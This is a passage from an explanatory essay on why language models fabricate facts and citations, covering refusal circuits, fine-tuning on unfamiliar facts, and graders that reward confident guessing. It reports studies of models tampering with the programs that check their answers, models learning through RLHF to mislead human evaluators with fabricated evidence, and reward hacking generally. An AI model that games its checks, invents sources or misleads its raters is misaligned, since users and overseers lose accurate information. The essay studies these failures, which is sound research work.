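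Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. Post-training apparently connected refusal to this existing signal. The signal seems to have a function in the base model too, since increasing the "unknown" feature reduced how much later parts of the model attended to the name when looking up facts about it.

Gemma's statements about its own knowledge were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Researchers who relied on its stated confidence would therefore have missed most of the information in its activations.

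A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it, so the researchers also looked for a feature that predicted errors among the questions a Gemma chat model did attempt. In ordinary text, the best such feature was active on statements that something was undisclosed or still under investigation. It predicted errors with an AUC of 0.73, which is clearly better than chance, but a model that used it to decide when to abstain would decline many questions it could answer and still get many others wrong.

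### The refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped how those features influenced one another on a given prompt. Because the map describes the replacement and not Claude itself, they tested it by changing the same features in Claude.

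One test case was a name that Claude did not recognise, Michael Batkin. Without the usual chat format, Claude completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sports figure. The map traces the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which the chat format itself activates. Refusal is therefore the default, and something has to switch it off before the model can answer. A group of "unfamiliar name" features, which any name seems to activate at first, also pushes the model towards refusal.

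When Claude is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

The researchers could switch refusal off and, less reliably, on. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". Activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

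The same circuit can misfire on citations. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study, Claude said it could not confidently name one.

In the Karpathy case, several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly, the "can't answer" features became more active and Claude eventually declined to answer. Activating the same features in the question about Batson made Claude invent an answer, and stronger activation increased the effect. The likely explanation is that Claude recognised Karpathy's name and this switched off the refusal, even though Claude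 could not recall a paper of his.

If models generally decide whether to answer this way, they should be most at risk of error with names and subjects familiar enough to switch off refusal but not familiar enough to recall in detail. Kalai's dissertation would fit this pattern, since all three chatbots had clearly learned what he works on, although nobody has traced the circuit in that case. The Karpathy answer misattributes a real paper, so it better explains why a model answers at all than how it invents a title. It is also a single example, from a model that answered without a chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues say their maps give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they publish the successes.

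The example is evidence against knowing fabrication in that case. Claude lacked the fact and failed to detect this, because the signal that should have warned it indicated that it knew the answer. Lindsey and colleagues leave open whether the circuit reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only a guess based on how familiar the name is.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) supports this interpretation with a larger sample. It separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about the subject, like the Karpathy answer, from errors that do not. A model trained to decline 1,000 questions that led to the second kind of error declined only 28% of those that led to the first. Even training it directly on the first kind raised this to only 33%. The paper attributes this to the activations behind the first kind of error, which are specific to each subject and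 have no common pattern for the model to learn.

### Wrong answers from a model that can give the right one

Models sometimes get a fact wrong even though they have learned it. To separate these errors from ignorance, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, 2024) asked three open-weight models each trivia question six times. They classed a model as ignorant of a fact if it never answered correctly, and as knowing the fact if it answered correctly every time. They then used a different prompt to ask each model the questions it knew.

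The new prompts ranged from an instruction to be factual and precise to a series of similar questions with wrong answers. With these prompts, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had previously always answered correctly. The series of wrong answers caused the most errors, but even the instruction to be factual produced errors in 4% to 12% of cases. Under that instruction, Mistral 7B said the Java Trench was in the Pacific instead of the Indian Ocean.

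Adding a further instruction to answer accurately despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made when they knew the answer, but at most about 3% of the errors they made when they didn't. Researchers can therefore use rewording as a test, because an error that disappears when the prompt's wording changes can't be due to a missing fact.

But such an error need not be deceptive either, because the new prompt may have made the wrong answer easier to retrieve. A probe that had to distinguish correct answers, ignorance and errors despite knowledge was right about half the time for most prompts and 60 to 70% of the time after the series of wrong answers, compared with 33% by chance. The activations therefore contain some information about the cause of an error, but too little to diagnose individual cases. The study also excludes questions that a model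 answered correctly only some of the time. Many references probably fall into this group, since GPT-4.1 often reproduced only parts of them in Niimi's test.

Models can be certain of a wrong answer even when they know the right one. In a follow-up, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first word or word fragment, its lead over the next most likely candidate, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By these thresholds, models were certain in 10% to 40% of the errors they made despite knowing the answer.

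In one comparison, 27% of Llama's confident errors occurred under both of two quite different prompts. Chance would have given under 4%, so these errors were not random. More training or a larger model did not help. About a fifth of such errors had a probability above 0.5 in the base version of Mistral and above 0.9 in its instruction-tuned version. Gemma's 27-billion-parameter model was as confident in its errors as the 9-billion one, or slightly more so.

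One of the two prompts describes a weak student, Bob, who only needs to pass a test on which guessing is better than leaving a blank. A model that continues this text with a wrong answer may be accurately predicting what Bob would write. The other prompt, in which a child asks for help with a school project, also produced confident errors and is harder to explain this way. All the models were fairly small and answered in a few words, so the percentages may not apply to current reasoning models. A stricter certainty threshold would not solve the problem, because the model would also have to withhold the many correct answers that have low certainty.

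### What a readable signal shows

A probe that predicts errors from a model's activations may be responding to something that merely accompanies those errors, such as an unfamiliar name or a difficult question. Kadavath and colleagues' predictor did much worse on some new tasks than on trivia, as one would expect if it had partly learned what hard trivia questions look like.

Even an accurate signal may not stop a model from fabricating. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that a probe could use to separate invented entities from real ones perfectly. But this direction made refusal words less likely, which pushed the model towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of "Norlandia", which does not exist, the model still answered. The layer under study was already about 99% committed to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The rest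 of the activation was typically about 12 times as large as the part that detected the fake, and overwhelmed it.

This is consistent with the finding by Ferrando and colleagues that an "unknown" feature promoted refusal. A model can contain several signals that distinguish real names from invented ones, and post-training may have connected only some of them to its decision to answer. Researchers therefore have to test each signal by changing it. Adding a large amount of a feature shows that it can alter the output, but the model may never reach such a state in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues added theirs at about twice the size of the model's entire activation at that layer. Removing a feature gives better evidence that the model normally relies on it, and refusals fell when they removed theirs.

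How researchers classify the answers also matters. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for standard phrases. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) instead uses a grader that is not told how each answer was produced. The grader distinguishes plain refusals from claims that the entity does not exist, admissions of uncertainty and claims of inability. A feature that makes a model refuse everything is much weaker evidence of self-knowledge than one that makes it admit it has never come across a particular name.

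Reasoning models have another chance to use such signals because they can reconsider an answer before giving it. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes find information about whether an answer is correct in particular layers of these models, and that this information is closely related to when the models reflect on their work. But it also describes research in which this reflection mostly confirmed the first answer.

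None of these signals is enough to show that a model is lying. An "unfamiliar name" feature carries information about a name, but to fabricate a citation knowingly, a model needs usable information about that particular citation. Researchers have used probes to look for this more specific signal, both on fabricated citations and on models they had trained to bluff. A high score on those probes would also show only that the information is present.

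## Fine-tuning on facts the model never learned

Gemma's base model already had an internal signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training apparently connected it to refusal. But if the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning contain facts a model never learned, they can instead teach it to produce an answer of the right form whether or not it knows the correct one. This can happen without any reward for guessing, even if every example is true.

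### What one training example reinforces

Suppose a developer's training data include the question three chatbots got wrong about the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. The person writing the example answer looks it up and correctly gives "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", Carnegie Mellon, 2001. But the base model has not retained the title.

Training goes through the answer word by word. At each position the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the answer's next word. The update raises that probability and lowers those of the alternatives. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to opening with a title and 0.4 to opening with "I don't know". If the answer opens with a title, the penalty is about 0.5, and the update shifts probability from "I don't know" to the title. The model might give only 0.001 to the title's first word, "Probabilistic". The penalty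 there is 6.9, so the update pushes hard towards that word too.

Only this example links Kalai's name to "Probabilistic", so the model may need many passes over it before it can recall the title. But thousands of other examples also open with an answer instead of an admission of ignorance, and their updates add up. The penalty applies whether or not the model could have known the answer, so after a pass or two, the model may have learned to answer such questions with a title, a university and a year without having learned this title.

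### Two tests from 2024

Researchers had suspected this for some time before two studies tested it, on models that are now old. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, put the idea precisely. When a model can't connect questions to their answers, it can still lower its penalty by giving all of them the same well-chosen spread of answers, which they call a "blind guess":

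P_unf = arg min_P Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the example answer to question i, and L is the penalty. The question itself does not appear in the formula. In supervised fine-tuning, the best blind guess is the mix of answers in those examples.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 7B, after measuring how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. They trained one model on multiple-choice exam questions whose answers were spread evenly over A to D. For a second model, they changed the unfamiliar examples so that half had the answer B and half had C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's towards half B and half C.

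They also varied the labels on short trivia questions. A model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the researchers relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model increasingly declined to answer instead. As a control, they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, and the model's answers did not vary with familiarity. Which questions had the label therefore mattered more than how many did.

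This is good evidence that example answers determine what a model does when it hasn't learned the relevant fact. But it comes from one small model, fine-tuned on one task at a time. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions and does not settle what happens with partly familiar ones. Many references are partly familiar, as Kalai's dissertation was to the chatbots.

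Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested how training a model on new facts affects its knowledge of facts it already has. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and questions such as "Where is Benedict located?" To find out what the base model knew, they gave it each question with ten different sets of worked examples and collected 170 answers to each question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was true of 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

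The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all. With half the examples unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. With all of them unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%, and on the facts that the base model had known best, from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple equation fitted the results well:

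accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples)

Learning an unknown fact thus did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. The harm extended to kinds of questions absent from the training data, so training on where places are could cause errors about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers with no basis in its knowledge.

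### Guessing or forgetting

Later work casts doubt on that conclusion. A habit of guessing would explain wrong answers to questions the model could never answer, but it is less clear why it would make the model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in small Qwen and Llama models, where accuracy on known facts fell by about 15 percentage points. They then taught a model which countries a set of invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

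The model knew neither the places with realistic names nor the places with codes for names beforehand, so a habit of guessing would have caused about the same damage in both cases. Fine-tuning on a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by at most 4. Names with some code mixed in had intermediate effects.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. In their simplified account,

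change in the score for "Greece" when asked about Milan = η · A · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, A depends only on the answers, and the last term is the overlap between the model's internal vectors for Bergadena and Milan. A random code overlaps less with Milan, so learning it does less damage. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, the loss shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

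Gekhman and colleagues' numbers are therefore probably better evidence of forgetting than of a habit of guessing. But the interference result doesn't refute Kang and colleagues, because Kaplan and colleagues count only wrong answers to questions the model previously answered correctly, and a model that invents a paper often had no right answer to forget. Interference might contribute to references that combine parts of several real ones, though neither study tested references.

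The distribution of unknown facts also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a degree subject and a university, and taught a model about some of them before fine-tuning. When every fine-tuning example about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model did know. Even a few unknown examples greatly reduced accuracy if the data contained no known ones of the same kind. One conjecture is that references could be vulnerable to this, because a model may remember many titles but hardly any page numbers or identifiers, so nearly every example containing one would be unfamiliar.

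### Unfamiliar claims in ordinary training data

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) applied the test to ordinary instruction data, 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. They had another model split the example answers into separate claims and write five questions about each, then checked whether the base version of Qwen3 4B could consistently recall the claim. It consistently recalled 79% of the claims that required knowledge. The other 21% were unfamiliar to this model, although a larger one would presumably know more of them.

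The researchers then built three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied whether all, half or none of the claims requiring knowledge were familiar to the model. They asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. An automated fact-checker confirmed 51.8% of the claims from the model trained only on familiar material, compared with 39.5% for the half-familiar set and 39.1% for the unfamiliar one. The three models refused 214, 13 and 4 times, respectively.

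The refusals fit Kang and colleagues' account well. With the unfamiliar claims gone, the 302 refusals were probably the main examples left of how to respond to an unfamiliar question. However, half-familiar data did as badly as wholly unfamiliar data, so the harm was not proportional to unfamiliarity. The answers also differed in their number of claims, which the researchers did not control. Still, the result makes it less surprising that most of the rise in fabricated citations in Naboulsi's comparison of training stages appears at supervised fine-tuning.

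### Learning from another model's reasoning

Developers often fine-tune a reasoning model (the student) on chains of thought from a stronger model (the teacher), a practice called distillation. The teacher's chains may contain facts that the student lacks. They may also contain references that the teacher invented, as more than half of the attempts in *ResearchMath-14K* did. Keeping only chains with a correct final answer would not necessarily filter out those that cite an invented paper along the way.

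Training a model on facts it doesn't know can cause the same harm whether the facts appear in a chain of thought or in a short answer. Dang and colleagues trained models on reasoning such as "Darreus Hsiao's major is Dentistry. Dentistry belongs to Medicine." When the models didn't know the people described, they became worse at that reasoning task and at plain factual questions, including questions about real facts from Wikidata. However, these chains were only a few sentences long and much simpler than those of a current reasoning model.

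Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, measured a more realistic case. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 chains of thought that DeepSeek-V3.2 had written for medical exam questions, then tested it on 1,273 new questions. Its majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%, and its confidence became better calibrated. But another model, checking the reasoning step by step, found a factual error in 50.3% of the steps, up from 30.6% before training. DeepSeek-V3.2's own rate was 17.3%. Two clinical experts, who did not know which model had written each step, also found an error rate about 13 percentage points higher after training.

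Filtering by the final answer would not have solved this. On questions the student got right both before and after distillation, the error rate still rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. In a small share of the training chains, the teacher had seen the correct option and reasoned towards it. Removing those chains reduced the increase by about a quarter.

One explanation is that the student learned to write like an expert without having the expert's knowledge. This fits the finding that errors increased less with a weaker teacher, whose chains presumably contained less that was new to the student, and with larger students. But Mistral 7B, which began with much lower accuracy and presumably lacked more of the facts, made fewer errors after distillation (49.1% of steps, down from 56.5%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that it gained basic competence at the task, and they leave open what caused the other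 students' errors. They did not test which facts in the teacher's chains each student already knew.

Distillation also seems to make short factual answers less accurate. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, found that five models trained this way had average accuracy 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points lower on two trivia tests than the models they started from. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) argues that student models inherit the teacher's overconfidence, which leads them to hallucinate where they lack the facts. But *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) finds that distillation that adds new knowledge can help a student solve even the hardest questions, so unfamiliar material is not always harmful.

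Student models may learn to fabricate sources from their teachers' chains of thought, but this remains a conjecture because none of these distillation studies counts invented references. The closest evidence is an analogous result from Wang (2026), in which models could either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checked the answer. A small fraction of tampering examples in the fine-tuning data was enough to teach models to tamper. Inventing a paper is a different behaviour, though it may spread as easily.

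### Labelling unfamiliar examples "I don't know"

If unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess, developers can relabel them. Gekhman and colleagues took their dataset in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model trained on the relabeled data answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43.0% right.

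Right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. The model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided, which is worthwhile for someone who wants reliable references. Accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at 61.8% when training continued to 50 passes, so the relabelling prevented most of the damage from long training.

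Becker and colleagues' version for longer answers removes unfamiliar claims and replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. In the biographies, this raised the share of confirmed claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the number of confirmed claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The model also refused 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4. Most of these refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model made things up.

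On another test, half the questions were about invented things and half had real answers. Judging from Becker and colleagues' scores, their method raised refusals from 51% to 79% on the unanswerable questions and from 24% to 47% on the answerable ones. Some of the extra refusals were reasonable, since a small model would have got many of the answerable questions wrong. Others were clearly unreasonable. On an instruction-following test, the model refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing.

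The labels also have to match what the particular model knows. An "I don't know" that is right for a small model would teach a larger one to decline questions it can answer. Kang and colleagues' randomly placed labels show the effect of abstentions that don't match the model's knowledge. Developers can instead leave out unfamiliar examples. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta aligned the fine-tuning data for Llama 3 with what the model had learned in pretraining. But filtering also discards the examples that could have taught the model when to abstain.

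In a long answer, such as a literature review, a model should include the references it can recall and omit the rest, rather than refuse the whole request. Kang and colleagues note that training examples tailored to what a model knows are expensive to collect, so they used reinforcement learning with a grader trained to give low scores to claims it could not recognise. The share of true facts in Llama 2's biographies rose from 47% after supervised fine-tuning to 64%. It reached only 53% with an ordinary grader, which tended to overrate unfamiliar claims.

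## How scoring and rewards favour a confident guess

Kang and colleagues' biography experiments show that changing only the grader can change how much a model invents. Even a grader that checks every answer can encourage invention if it gives an honest "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. A grader that doesn't check answers can also encourage it by giving high scores to those that merely look well supported.

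### The arithmetic of guessing

Under binary grading, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, because some answer must have a positive chance of being right. The result also applies to models with a search tool, which still score higher on average by guessing when the search finds nothing.

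The obvious remedy is to charge for mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the examiner's threshold. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. At 90% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, apparently a slip, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. Setting t to 0 gives binary grading.

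The same arithmetic applies to a bibliography. Suppose a user asks for 20 references and the model can recall 12. If each correct entry earns a point and false entries carry no penalty, inventing the other eight loses no points and might gain one by luck. If each false entry loses 3 points, a list padded with eight false entries scores 12 − 24 = −12, while the honest list of 12 scores 12.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the scores per 100 questions are calculated from them.

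| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher if only right answers count, although it made almost three times as many mistakes. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per mistake reverses the order. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models score lower than one that always abstains. But these penalties are hypothetical, and either model might have answered fewer questions if its instructions had mentioned them.

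### What the main benchmarks reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining. Eight of the ten came from two public leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions from dozens of academic fields.

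The exception was WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than an answer with hallucinations, because the rubric assigns 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. Humanity's Last Exam uses accuracy as its main score. It separately measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy, and most models were very poorly calibrated, with errors above 70%.

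Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much, because developers focus mostly on the established benchmarks. They propose changing those benchmarks so that each question includes the penalty for a mistake and an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, t. Some entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

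A model can't know how cautious to be unless the instructions state the threshold. If the penalty is secret, a model that suits a lenient examiner will do badly with a strict one, but the same model can do well with both if it is told the penalty. An examiner could also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as t rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, which requires the model to decide sensibly when to answer but not to put a number on its confidence.

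### How an update turns scores into habits

Unlike a benchmark score, a reward in reinforcement learning changes the model. A correctness reward that gives no credit for abstaining has the same form as a binary benchmark.

In one widely used kind of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same question many times, and the update compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt's advantage, Aᵢ, is its reward minus the average reward of the group:

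Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

The update makes everything in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A larger advantage, in either direction, produces a larger change. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, which affects the size of the change but not its direction.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at naming a dissertation. It gives the right title three times, gives a wrong one nine times, and answers "I don't know" four times. Under binary grading, the average reward is 3/16, or about 0.19. Each right answer therefore has an advantage (its reward minus the average) of 0.81, and each wrong answer or abstention has one of −0.19. The advantages of the 12 attempts that gave a title add up to +0.75, and those of the four abstentions add up to −0.75. The update therefore moves the model away from abstaining and towards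 giving a title, even though three-quarters of the titles were wrong.

With a penalty of 3 for mistakes, the average reward is −1.5. A right answer now has an advantage of +2.5, a wrong one −1.5, and an abstention +1.5. These advantages add up to −6 for the attempts that gave a title and +6 for the abstentions, so training on the same 16 attempts now makes the model abstain more.

Under binary grading, a model can't learn to guess from questions on which its guesses never succeed, because every attempt earns zero and there is no difference in reward to learn from. It would have to learn to guess on questions where guessing sometimes works, such as multiple-choice questions, and carry the habit over to obscure references, where guessing almost never works. Experiments that change the reward could test whether this happens.

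A reward for the final answer does not depend on the sources a model cites while reasoning. If the model invents a paper and then reaches the right answer, the update reinforces the invention along with the rest of the attempt. But if it invents papers just as often in attempts that fail, the effects cancel out on average. A correctness reward therefore explains wrong short answers better than it explains padded bibliographies. A reward for answers that look well sourced explains those bibliographies more directly.

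### Graders who do not open the sources

Many questions have no answer key, so developers use preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

where x is the request, y is the model's answer and r is the reward model's score. The last term measures how far the model, π, has moved from an earlier version of itself, π_ref, and β determines how heavily this counts against it. As Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, r squeezes many different qualities into a single number. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score.

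Scoring is especially likely to reward a confident guess when the guess is a reference, because the reward model is given only the text of the request and the answer. Its score can reflect whether a cited paper exists only if the human raters looked up citations often enough to influence their choices, or if the reward model happens to have learned about that paper. Replacing the raters with another language model does not solve the problem unless that model can search, because its knowledge has gaps too.

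The larger the penalty for a fake reference, the less checking is needed to discourage fakes. Suppose a reference that passes as real adds 1 point to an answer's score, a fake that the rater discovers subtracts 3, and raters check a fraction c of all references. An invented reference then changes the score by (1 − c) − 3c = 1 − 4c on average, which is a gain unless raters check at least a quarter of references. Raters who compare long answers under time pressure may well check fewer. Even among the academic reviewers in the *GhostCite* survey, most did not check references thoroughly.

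### Reward models that mark down doubt

A grader who can't check a claim may judge it by its wording. Several studies have found that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with an added expression of certainty, and −1.86 for hedged ones. The human annotators whose preferences are used to train such models had a similar bias against hedging, but they did not favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in the answers they rejected.

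The bias is therefore more against expressing doubt than in favour of emphatic confidence. This favours invented references, because a bibliography entry is a plain statement with no place for a qualification such as "I think the second author was Smith".

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) added confidence scores to the ends of answers and found that reward models favoured high stated confidence. The paper suggests this bias may explain why models become overconfident after preference training.

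Newer reward models have the same problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one that then led a major ranking. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers and left others plain. All five models scored plain wrong answers above hedged ones, though a sensible grader would do the opposite. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

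Fein and colleagues then found and removed the direction in each reward model's activations that corresponded to hedging. Afterwards, every model scored plain wording higher on questions where it had ranked the answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly. The models evidently contained some information about which questions they were likely to misjudge, but the bias against hedging had masked it.

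Not every bias of this kind would encourage a model to invent sources. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did. Rewarding jargon might encourage answers full of references, but a vague answer doesn't need to cite anything.

### Training a model to convince its raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models better at persuading people than at being right. In their reading task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They trained it with a reward model based on either people's judgments of such arguments or chatbot users' general preferences. In a programming task, they rewarded another model for passing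 the two easiest tests for each problem, which roughly matched how people checked the programs.

The researchers then paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for judging correctly. Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each and access to the passage. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the models' outputs after the models were trained than before, although the number of correct outputs barely rose. The share of wrong outputs they accepted on the reading task rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the specialised reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

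Wen and colleagues report that the reading model made up evidence both before and after this training. Its fabrications were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training, and people found them more convincing afterwards. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of statistics that the researchers classify as fabricated. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

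A probing method that almost perfectly detected a deliberately sabotaged model did little better than chance on these models. One possible explanation is that they had learned what convinces people without representing it as false, but the probe may also have failed to transfer.

The main result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to 482. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passages. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

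They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the full passage, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore made a large difference, but part of the original pattern depended on the older model or the way it answered.

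Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and doubt that these explain most of the effect there. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who argue that the missing passage is realistic because people with limited time cannot check a long document for every answer. They add that shortened inputs are common in popular training software.

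The percentages from the reading task are therefore poor evidence of what ordinary preference training does. But the disputed set-up resembles the situation in which a model invents a source, because in both the model lacks the information and the grader has not opened the document. Training can then improve little except how convincing the answer looks. When the model and the grader both had the text, training could also reward accuracy.

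### Objections to the incentive account

Benchmarks test models after training, so they cannot teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that developers want to do well on the leaderboards and therefore build models that guess. This is plausible, but the survey of benchmarks does not establish it, because companies rarely publish the rewards they use in training. The pressure from leaderboards is evidently not overwhelming, since OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

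Developers also penalise hallucination. In its published guidelines, OpenAI prefers its models to admit uncertainty rather than give confident information that may be wrong, and Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories. They argue, however, that such efforts work against most other scores. A developer can easily train a model not to open its replies with "Certainly", because this has little effect on other tests, but training it to abstain lowers its score on any binary benchmark where some of its guesses would have been right. Graders can also penalise only the fabrications they notice, so penalties may remove clumsy fabrications and leave convincing ones.

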